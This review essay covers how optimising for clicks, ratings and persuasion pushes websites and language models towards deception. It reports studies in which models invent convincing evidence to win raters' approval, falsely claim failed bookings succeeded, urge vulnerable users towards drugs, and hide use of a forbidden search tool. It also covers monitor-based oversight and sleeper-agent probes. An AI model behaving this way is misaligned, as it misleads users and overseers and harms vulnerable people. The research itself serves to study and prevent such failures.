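Suppose a subscription service offers a free first month. Version A of its page shows the later price beside the sign-up button, and version B moves it to small grey text at the bottom. Of 1,000 visitors to each version, 100 sign up on A and 130 on B. Of those who sign up, 95 on A and 80 on B know they will have to pay. The company sees only the total sign-ups, so it keeps B, even though B has fewer informed customers. The designer may have moved the price only to tidy the page. Refund requests and complaints could reveal the problem, but a two-week test ends before anyone is charged.

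The next test starts from version B, so misleading details can build up over many rounds. The process resembles best-of-n selection with live visitors in place of the reward model, and it does not require AI.

Companies also adopt dark patterns on purpose. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), a study of about 11,000 shopping websites, describes firms that sold online shops tools for displaying fake orders. One advertised this on a page titled "Fake it till you make it". A company that runs A/B tests will keep a feature like this if it raises sales, so it's impossible to tell from the finished page whether anyone set out to deceive.

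### How much dark patterns change what people accept

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, ran an experiment structured like an A/B test. They asked 1,963 American adults about their attitudes to privacy, then offered them a dubious identity-protection service with a monthly fee. One group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw a mild dark pattern, which labelled acceptance as "recommended" and replaced the decline button with "other options". A third group saw an aggressive version, which also made people sit through information screens and answer a confusingly worded question before they could decline.

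In the first group, 11.3% of people accepted the service, compared with 25.8% in the second and 41.9% in the third. Each person saw a randomly chosen version, so the design itself explains differences this large. A company could also detect them quickly, because telling 25.8% from 11.3% takes only about 110 people per version, which a small shop might get in a day.

Only the aggressive version angered people, so a company that tracked complaints alongside sign-ups might reject it and keep the mild one, which still more than doubled acceptance. People with less education were especially susceptible to the mild version. In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz compared individual tactics and found that hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to declining were among the most effective.

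### Whether AI agents can stand in for users

A company could also test its designs on AI agents that operate a web browser, which would be cheaper than testing on people. This works only if the same designs fool both people and agents. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) gave people and agents the same tasks, such as buying a bouquet from a shop that preselected premium shipping. There were 600 tasks on AI-generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. A dark pattern counted as effective if it achieved its aim, such as getting the buyer to pay for premium shipping.

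The researchers recruited 200 people and did not warn them about the dark patterns. The patterns worked in 31.0% of attempts on the generated sites and 33.4% on the real ones. Neither people nor agents made these errors on versions of the generated sites without dark patterns.

Agents fell for dark patterns much more often than people did. The rate given in the paper's summary, over 70%, is accurate for the four agents with the simplest software around the model when tested on the generated sites. On the real sites, only one agent exceeded 70%. The most resistant agent, OpenAI's o3 with software called Browser-Use, fell for 59.6% of the dark patterns on generated sites and 55.0% on real ones.

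The table shows how often each kind of dark pattern worked. The last column averages the four simplest agents.

| Dark pattern | People, generated sites | People, real sites | Agents, generated sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking (adding costs or products without consent) | 55% | 31% | 72% |
| Obstruction (making an unwanted choice laborious) | 44% | 47% | 97% |
| Forced action (demanding an extra step, such as registration) | 34% | 46% | 66% |
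| Misdirection (confusing wording or layout) | 23% | 35% | 57% |
| Urgency (countdowns and low-stock messages) | 23% | 14% | 79% |
| Social proof (claims of popularity) | 18% | 20% | 90% |

Claims of popularity were the second most effective tactic against agents, but among the least effective against people. A company that used these agents to choose between designs could end up with fake popularity notices, even though a hidden fee would have fooled more customers.

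More capable agents were often easier to fool. In the Qwen2.5-VL family, dark patterns succeeded about 40% of the time against the smallest model and 74% against the largest. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, their success rate rose from about 38% to 71% when the model could write up to 16,384 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning instead of 256. With o3, more reasoning made little difference.

Part of the increase may arise because an agent that gets lost before the checkout can't fall for a trick there, and the smallest Qwen model completed only 12% of its tasks. But when Gemini's reasoning limit rose from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, it completed fewer tasks and still fell for more dark patterns, so task completion doesn't explain the whole increase. In one case, Gemini closed a pop-up urging it to "secure" an air fryer, then reasoned that the pop-up might be a sign of a good product and bought that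 air fryer. All of these agents used models from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may behave differently.

Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) found people and agents more alike in *SusBench*, which tested 29 people and five agents on dark patterns inserted into 55 live consumer websites. Both groups avoided preselected options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time, but avoided fake social proof, guilt-inducing wording and forced action more than 85% of the time. In *DECEPTICON*, by contrast, social proof had worked 90% of the time on the simplest agents. How well an agent predicts human behaviour seems to depend on the agent and the design.

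The results for people are more consistent. In both studies, popularity claims were weak and hidden or preselected extras were among the stronger tactics. Results differed for forced action, which worked on people in 46% of attempts on the real sites in *DECEPTICON* but less than 15% of the time in *SusBench*. Still, hiding information from people seems to work better than openly pressuring them, and people may complain about it less because they don't notice it.

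### Pages written by language models

An A/B test can only select from the versions someone supplies, and language models now write many of them. In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024) asked 20 people to build pages for an invented shoe shop with ChatGPT. Half made a product catalogue, and half made a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. The participants then asked ChatGPT twice to increase sales or sign-ups, without suggesting how. The researchers excluded anyone who asked for specific design changes or used words such as "force".

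Six of the 20 first versions contained dark patterns. After the two further requests, all 20 did, with an average of five per page. ChatGPT invented discounts, customer testimonials and limited-time offers for the pages and gave no warning about them. Only four participants raised concerns when the researchers asked about the result.

The study had no comparison group that asked ChatGPT to improve the page in some other way, so it can't separate the effect of the sales goal from the effect of two more rounds of additions. Developers might also replace invented testimonials before launch, treating them as placeholders. But the participants were mostly satisfied with their pages, which suggests that some would have published them unchanged.

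Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Deception at Scale*, compared instructions that gave a model business goals such as maximising sales, usability goals such as clear feedback, or no goal. They had four models generate 1,080 parts of shopping websites, such as search panels and membership forms, and interaction designers labelled the results by hand.

| Goal in the instructions | Parts with at least one deceptive design |
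|---|---|
| Usability | 46.7% |
| None | 52.5% |
| Business | 68.3% |

Dark patterns were common even when nobody had asked for a design that would increase sales. Every banner advertising deals contained a dark pattern, compared with 5.6% of search panels. In a follow-up test, instructions based on human values reduced deceptive designs more than instructions about usability or explicit requests to avoid such designs.

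The features labelled deceptive varied widely in seriousness. About a fifth were colours meant to encourage action, such as a red button to create urgency, which many people would call ordinary salesmanship. Others were clearly worse, including a membership page that let customers pause but not cancel.

These models were following instructions and had not been trained on sales. None of the studies cited here trained a model on live sign-ups or purchases and counted dark patterns in its pages before and after. Meta trained AdLlama on real clicks but didn't check whether its advertisements were misleading. For web pages, the closest thing to such training is the method Cuvin and colleagues used to create their test sites. One model wrote a dark pattern, an agent attempted the task, and the result could guide the next version. The researchers ran only one round, to avoid tailoring the designs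 to that agent, and they asked for dark patterns from the start. Their method therefore can't show whether a model would become deceptive just from being trained to increase sales.

There is good reason to expect that training a model on sign-ups would make it use dark patterns more often, because models already put them in about half of the page parts they write, and they can raise sign-ups substantially. Suppose that pages with dark patterns start at 52.5% of a model's output and get two percentage points more sign-ups than other pages. With β = 0.02, the formula for the best trade-off between reward and drift raises their share to 75%. If the advantage is instead 14.5 points, as it was for the mild design in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, their share exceeds 99%. These estimates are rough because they treat all dark patterns as equally effective, and a red button surely gains fewer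 sign-ups than a missing decline button.

### Dark patterns in chatbot replies

A chatbot can steer users through conversation alone. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote the 660 prompts in *DarkBench*, which were meant to provoke six kinds of behaviour, and sent them to 14 models. Three of those models then judged all the replies, including their own.

| Category | Behaviour | Share of replies |
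|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing a text's meaning while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% |
| User retention | Trying to create a sense of friendship | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content | 55% |
| Anthropomorphisation | Implying that the chatbot is a person or has feelings | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Being even slightly dishonest to reinforce the user's views | 13% |

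On average, 48% of the models' replies contained dark patterns, and the rates for individual models ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The prompts were designed to bring out this behaviour, so the rates don't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. Some of the categories also fit the idea of a dark pattern poorly, since a user who asks for harmful content and gets it hasn't been manipulated, and a model can change a text's meaning by mistake when summarising it.

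The models date from 2024 or earlier, and none of the studies cited here repeats the test on newer ones. A more recent audit, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), measured sycophancy differently, by counting instances in longer conversations. ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic than ChatGPT-4o and disagreed with users more often, but it still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn, a figure that can't be compared directly with the 13% in *DarkBench*. *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025) tests instead whether models can recognise manipulative text. Scores ranged from 65.2% to 89.7%, and models had particular trouble with text that undermines a person's autonomy.

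People have trouble recognising some manipulative tactics in chatbot replies. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 participants pairs of replies, one manipulative and one neutral, in 11 situations. Participants readily noticed invasions of privacy, commercial bias and false claims of authority. They often took flattery, politeness and long-windedness for normal chatbot behaviour, especially when they were concentrating on a task or doubted their own judgement. Most resisted a tactic once they saw it as deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or preferred the manipulative reply because it was comforting, convenient or entertaining. An A/B test based on which reply users liked better would count those preferences in favour of manipulation.

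## Models trained on the approval of raters and users

AI companies train chatbots on people's judgments of their replies. Some judgments come from paid raters, who compare or grade replies, and others from users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Raters and users can judge only what they can see in the time they have, so a wrong answer that looks right gets as much approval as a right one.

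Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 hard questions right, and raters approve 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, for a total of 65 approvals. If the model learns to answer ten more questions correctly, it gets 70 approvals. It also gets 70 if it still answers only 50 correctly but makes its wrong answers convincing enough that raters approve 50% of them. Training rewards both changes equally, and on hard questions, making wrong answers more convincing may be easier than answering more questions correctly.

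Training can similarly reward flattery, because people often like to hear that they are right. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, sets out conditions under which people's recorded preferences bias the reward towards flattery, which then shifts the model's behaviour.

### Wrong answers that pass inspection

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured both accuracy and approval on two tasks, using real evaluators.

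In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators saw the passage and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which take most people about 15 minutes to read, so evaluators had to skim and rely on the argument. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. Evaluators had ten minutes to judge it and could run it on their own tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the dataset's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

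Wen and colleagues used small models, Llama 2 7B for questions and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for programs. For questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare replies from two chatbots. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. This rule imitated the evaluators, who mostly wrote a few easy tests, and it matched human verdicts almost as well as the evaluators matched one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

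Thirty-five people then judged answers and ten students judged programs, without knowing whether the output came from before or after reinforcement learning.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
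| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while accuracy barely changed. The study's best-known figures, increases of 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points in false acceptance, come from the first and last rows. They count only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which problems it failed don't affect them. In the first row, after the model was trained, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

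Evaluators put in as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on questions both times and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Still, between 71% and 90% of them, depending on the setup, made more errors when judging the trained model. The programming result comes from only ten people, however, and narrowly meets the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049). When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model's errors misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

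### What the models learned to do

Even before reinforcement learning, the question-answering model invented evidence, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical. The model also sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and it supported wrong answers with plausible statistics, selective quotes from the passage, and causal reasoning errors that were harder to spot.

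The programming model's code was harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. It also had fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Evaluators therefore had to rely on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, yet people found its error easily.

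Reinforcement learning had used only a reward model or two fixed tests, so these tactics transferred to targets that were absent from training.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had used a probe on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appears in the prompt. That probe scored 99.3% at detecting the flawed code, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. A similar probe did little better than guessing on the models trained for approval, even after tuning. A possible reason is that these models' internal activity often contained no sign that their output was wrong.

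### The passages that the model never saw

A re-examination of the code weakens the question-answering result considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training program had cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that this left 88.6% of the training questions unanswerable. During reinforcement learning, the reward models did not receive the passage. When the researchers repeated the training, their models answered about 98% of questions with the same letter, either A or B.

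The model therefore could not realistically earn reward by being right more often. Chandna and colleagues then gave the whole passage to both the model and the reward model. They also switched to Llama 3.1 8B, which can read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

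This repeat covered only the Chatbot Arena version and had no human evaluators. It shows that a model that can see the passage can earn approval by becoming more accurate. It doesn't show whether the remaining wrong answers, 28% of the total, also became more convincing. Chandna and colleagues doubt that similar faults explain most of the programming result, even though the training cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

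In a reply published with the critique, Wen and colleagues argue that many training systems shorten texts, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to read it. The point about raters is reasonable, since people often approve work they can't check. But it doesn't justify hiding the passage from the model being trained, because an assistant can normally read the document it is asked about. The question-answering result applies best where the model can't find the right answer and the rater can't tell whether the model's answer is right.

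### Chatbots that single out vulnerable users

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on approval can reward deception. Carroll had already co-led a study of the danger with users in place of paid raters. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in four settings:

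- **Therapy talk.** A user who is tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or theft, asks for advice and likes to be encouraged.
- **Booking assistance.** The chatbot tries to book a table or a ticket, but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the error message and dislikes hearing about it.
- **Action advice.** The user is undecided about a harmful step, such as skipping medication. In the simulation, users who take the step enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation highly.
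- **Political questions.** The user reveals an opinion while asking a question and likes agreement.

In each round, the researchers collected conversations, kept those with the best and worst ratings, and trained the model to imitate the best and avoid the worst. Llama 3 had been through safety training and was almost harmless at first, except in some of the action-advice cases. Within a few rounds, it told a chef who had survived a heroin overdose that a small hit was a great idea, and claimed that restaurant bookings had succeeded when they had failed.

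At this stage every simulated user rewarded such replies, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users vulnerable. The model received notes on each user, like those a chatbot's memory feature might store. The notes described vulnerable users as gullible or dependent and the others as independent. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the vulnerable 2% and treated everyone else properly. In an illustrative example, a user had shouted at his staff and his wife. The model praised him for facing his anger when the notes described him as independent, but when they described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert his dominance.

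### Why targeting earns the most reward

A model that can tell different kinds of users apart gets the most approval by giving each kind the responses those users reward. In the invented example below, each number is the chance of a thumbs-up.

| Reply | Ordinary users (98%) | Vulnerable users (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest advice | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Encouragement | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Giving everyone honest advice earns an average of 0.790 (0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.30). Giving everyone encouragement earns 0.116. The highest possible average, 0.802, comes from giving honest advice to ordinary users and encouragement to vulnerable ones. That is only 0.012 more than honest advice for everyone, a gain that a company tracking overall satisfaction would hardly notice.

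Even a gain this small can matter, because the formula for the best trade-off between reward and drift applies separately to each kind of conversation. With a vulnerable user, encouragement receives 0.60 more reward than honesty. If β is 0.1, the odds of encouragement grow by a factor of exp(6), or about 400, and its share of replies rises from 1% to about 80%. With an ordinary user, encouragement receives 0.70 less reward than honesty, and its share falls from 1% to about 0.001%. If vulnerable users are rare, the model may learn more slowly because it sees fewer examples, but the best policy stays the same, because the proportion of vulnerable users isn't part of the calculation. Williams and colleagues used a different training procedure, so these percentages don't predict their results, but the incentive is the same.

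If the model couldn't tell which users were vulnerable, it would have to treat everyone alike, and encouragement would increase overall approval only if more than 54% of users were vulnerable. Ordinary users' disapproval therefore protects vulnerable users only while the model can't tell the two groups apart. In further tests with half of the users vulnerable, the model learned to separate the groups by arbitrary traits, by subtle differences in the first message, or by the user's next reply, though sometimes less reliably. Carroll (2024), in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, warned that any memory of a particular user or rater lets a model exploit that person's weaknesses. Training on paid raters' approval is safer in this respect because the model usually has no information about who will rate its reply.

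The researchers told the simulated users what to like, so the experiments can't show how many real people would reward such advice. They do show that a model can learn to give it even if only a small minority of users reward it. Longer experiments, which gave the model up to ten turns to influence users, did not produce much more harm, but the training was unstable.

In an earlier version of the paper, Williams and colleagues found the same rise in harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, including the largest, with 27 billion weights. They also found that when a trained Llama model reasoned before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. Someone checking this reasoning for openly malicious plans would have missed most of the manipulation.

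### Safety training, filters and standard tests

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training. This made little difference, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

They also had GPT-4o-mini judge the highly rated conversations and remove the harmful ones before the model could learn from them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried worked well in every setting. In therapy talk and political questions, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones it missed. In booking assistance, filtering stopped the model from claiming false successes, but the model learned to discourage users from booking at all. When the tool failed for someone hoping to attend a film festival, for example, the model suggested that reading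 so many subtitles might be tiring. This also avoided mentioning the error, and the judge was less likely to flag it.

The researchers then ran the trained models through public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Higher scores are worse.

| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users vulnerable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
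| Therapy talk, 2% vulnerable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with safety examples | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking assistance | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Action advice | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

Judging by the scores, the trained behavior spread little to other traits. Two of the models became more sycophantic and somewhat more toxic, while the scores of the model that learned to lie about bookings did not change. Adding safety examples improved every score but did not make the model much safer in therapy conversations, so these tests would have falsely reassured a developer who relied on them.

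A normal score is especially weak evidence for the model trained with 2% vulnerable users, because the test questions include no notes about a gullible user. The tests also don't measure whether biased users make a model dishonest in general. Within the four settings, though, harmful behaviour transferred consistently between topics in the same setting, such as drugs and theft, and often from one setting to another.

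### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update reached all users on 25 April. By the 27th OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on the 28th it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* describes the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributes them to too much focus on short-term feedback.

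The thumbs data was only part of the explanation. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that removes one change at a time, so it is unknown how much the thumbs data contributed. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky, according to *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*.

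The update did well on OpenAI's automated tests before release, but none of the ones required for release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because a small group of users had liked it in an A/B test. The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it relied on the same kind of approval. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat such problems as grounds for blocking one.

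Unlike Williams and colleagues' experiments, the episode involved real users, but OpenAI found much less evidence of targeting than they did. It saw cases where memory made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

### Agents whose raters see only the result

An AI agent may search, run tools and make purchases before it reports back, and a rater who sees only the report can't tell how the agent got its result. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem using reward models and automatic scores as raters instead of people.

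In one task, agents answered questions by searching, but could also use a forbidden tool that supplied the correct answers. Before reinforcement learning, they used it less than 1% of the time. After training that rewarded only correct answers, all three models used it at least 99.7% of the time. They usually did not lie about it, but in 5% to 15% of cases they passed off the tool's answer as an ordinary search result.

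In another task, the agent played a professional whose private work log recorded a serious mistake or a dishonest act, and a user asked what had gone wrong. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, judged that the agent had deceived the user.

| Training | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 80.9% | 69.0% |
| Task reward only | 93.4% | 76.7% | 30.9% |
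| Task reward and safety examples | 92.5% | 75.6% | 18.1% |
| Task reward and a fixed monitor | 86.7% | 80.0% | 80.1% |
| Task reward and a trained monitor | 6.3% | 9.4% | 7.2% |

Li and colleagues write that training for task success drove deception to nearly 100% in all their tasks. The table doesn't support this, because deception was already common before training and fell in both Qwen models. Partial views don't fully explain the deception, since the reward model in this task received the whole record, including the private log, and evidently failed to penalise many of the deceptions it could have found there.

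These small open models date from 2025, so they update part of the evidence from Williams and colleagues, whose Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models date from 2024. Safety examples and fixed monitors mostly failed again, although safety examples helped Qwen3 8B in the role-playing task. This test did not cover the targeting of vulnerable users. Wen and colleagues' human study used models from 2023, and the repeat on the newer Llama 3.1 did not include human evaluators.

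The proposed remedy is to train a monitor alongside the agent:

1. The agent completes a task and earns a reward for the visible result.
2. The monitor, another language model, reads the full record. It either reports no problem or makes an accusation, quoting the agent's behaviour and the evidence against it.
3. A third model, the verifier, never changes. A simple program first confirms that the quotes appear in the record, and the verifier then judges whether they support the accusation.
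4. A supported accusation earns the monitor a reward and costs the agent a penalty.

The monitor trains faster than the agent so it can keep up with new ways of hiding things. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, honesty is the better strategy for the agent if the expected penalty exceeds what it gains from being misjudged. For example, if a forbidden tool raises an agent's success rate from 40% to 100%, the agent gains 0.6 on average. A penalty of 1 outweighs this gain only if the monitor catches the tool's use more than 60% of the time.

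The trained monitor reduced all three models' use of the forbidden search tool to 0.0%. The models answered 38% to 47% of questions correctly without the tool, compared with 16% to 33% before any training. The method also worked when a smaller model, Qwen2.5 3B, monitored Qwen3 8B.

But the monitor earns its reward by convincing a judge, so it too can learn to deceive the judge. When Li and colleagues removed the check on quotes, the verifier approved about half of the accusations it should have rejected, and the agent used the forbidden tool 99.9% of the time. The remedy needs at least one check that persuasive writing can't influence, such as whether a quoted sentence is really in the record.

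## Political conversation optimised on people's change of opinion

Researchers can reward a model for changing someone's opinion, which a thumbs-up doesn't measure because it only records that the person liked the reply. Wei and colleagues did this with a simulated juror. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did it with people in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, the largest experiment of its kind.

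Between December 2024 and May 2025, 42,357 people in the United Kingdom took part in three studies. Some joined more than one, which brought the total to 76,977 participations. Most participants talked with one of 19 language models that was instructed to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Hackenburg and colleagues compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 8 points means that participants ended up 8 points closer to the model's position than the control group did.

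### Choosing the reply most likely to persuade

The main training method used a reward model, in four steps:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which a model, usually GPT-4o, had tried to persuade someone, along with that person's opinion before and after.
2. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on these conversations to serve as the reward model. Given a conversation up to a certain point, it predicts how far the person's opinion will move.
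3. In a new conversation, the writing model produces at least 12 candidate replies at each turn (20 in the third study).
4. The reward model scores every candidate, and the system sends the one with the highest score. The person answers, and the process starts again.

The experiment used best-of-n selection, so all of the gain comes from choosing better among replies that the model might have written anyway. A tactic that appears in 1% of the model's replies will be among 12 candidates about 11% of the time, but one that appears in 0.01% of replies will be there only about 0.1% of the time. Reinforcement learning could make such a tactic common by rewarding it whenever it worked. This training could also backfire, as it did when Meta trained its ad-writing model for too long. The experiment therefore doesn't show how reinforcement learning on the same signal would have changed the model.

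Another reason Hackenburg and colleagues consider their result a lower bound is that all the candidates at a given turn followed the same instructions on how to persuade, so the reward model couldn't switch from, say, storytelling to statistics.

The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from the first study. The table shows each method's effect, in points, on two open models.

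| Model | Neither | Imitation | Reward model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |

Across the two models, the reward model added 2.32 points, while imitation added 0.26, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. One likely reason is that a large change of opinion can come from an easily persuaded person as well as from a persuasive message, and imitation copies the dialogue in both cases. The reward model learned from six times as many conversations, including unsuccessful ones, so it had a better chance of identifying which replies changed people's opinions.

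The small Llama model's persuasiveness rose from 5.93 to 8.97 points, which is the study's headline 51% increase. That brought it level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 8.6. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems, since a model of this size can run on a laptop. But the reward model that chose the Llama model's replies was a version of GPT-4o, and the researchers did not test a small reward model.

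### How far the gains extend

The same method had a much smaller effect on the leading commercial models of the time, adding about 0.63 points on average. Their candidate replies may have been too similar for the choice between them to matter much. OpenAI's changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 made a bigger difference, of 3.5 points, though outsiders can't tell which changes were responsible.

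The reward model was trained mostly on conversations with GPT-4o but helped the Llama models more, so what it learned about persuasive replies carried over to other models. It also worked in later studies, but these drew participants from the same paid panel and covered largely the same issues. Participants could leave after two turns and stayed for seven on average. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would hold such long political discussions with an AI outside a survey.

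Giving the system information about the person, such as their age, party and initial opinion, added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. This need not conflict with the targeting of vulnerable users that Williams and colleagues found. If personalisation moved 2% of participants by an extra 20 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average would rise by 0.4 points.

A month after participants talked with GPT-4o, 36% of the original effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another. Neither set used the reward model, so it is unknown whether replies selected by the reward model have a longer-lasting effect. Some participants in the first set read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. The message had a smaller effect at first (6.1 points, compared with 8.8), but after a month the two effects were almost equal (3.0 and 3.2 points). A reward based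 on opinions measured immediately afterwards would strongly favour the conversation, even though its advantage had almost disappeared a month later.

### More claims, and less accurate ones

Each model also received one of eight sets of instructions on how to persuade. Instructions to present facts and evidence were the most effective, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation, and each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion.

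The number of claims only partly explains persuasion. The reward model led the Llama models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would account for only about 0.35 points of its 2.32-point gain. The kind of claim matters too. In the third study, models instructed to cite what other people think made about 12 claims per conversation, compared with 4 under the simple instruction, but were slightly less persuasive.

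The researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. Its ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, but the share varied with the method of persuasion. Both columns below are in percentage points, and an asterisk marks a change that the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

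| Change | Persuasion | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the reward model to Llama models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training Llama models by imitation | +0.26* | +4.89 |
| Adding the reward model to commercial models (third study) | +0.80 | −0.30* |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |

Instructions to use facts also lowered accuracy in the most persuasive models. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under these instructions and 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in the second study, and 72% and 82% in the third.

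Hackenburg and colleagues write that the methods that increased persuasion "systematically decreased factual accuracy". That holds for the largest changes, but the reward model made commercial models slightly more persuasive without a detectable loss of accuracy. Larger models were both more persuasive and more accurate. Among open models with the same conversational training, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to build the model was associated with 1.8 points more persuasion and 5 percentage points more accuracy.

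The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. Opinions moved by 15.9 points in the 500 conversations that they predicted would be most persuasive, compared with 9.4 on average. These conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, about seven of them inaccurate (30%), while the average conversation contained 5.6 claims, about one of them inaccurate (16%).

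Accurate claims can also change people's minds, so a change of opinion is not in itself a sign of deception. The researchers measured how much opinions changed and how many claims were accurate, but not whether participants came to believe particular false claims.

### Whether the false claims did the persuading

Training a model on changes of opinion will reinforce false claims if they are especially persuasive. If they are a by-product of making more claims, a developer could filter them out without making the model much less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, based on two tests.

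In one test, researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. This did not make it significantly more persuasive than the ordinary instruction to use facts (the estimated difference was −0.73 points). But the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. With around nine claims per conversation, that is roughly one extra false claim in every four conversations, which is too few to show much about how persuasive false claims are.

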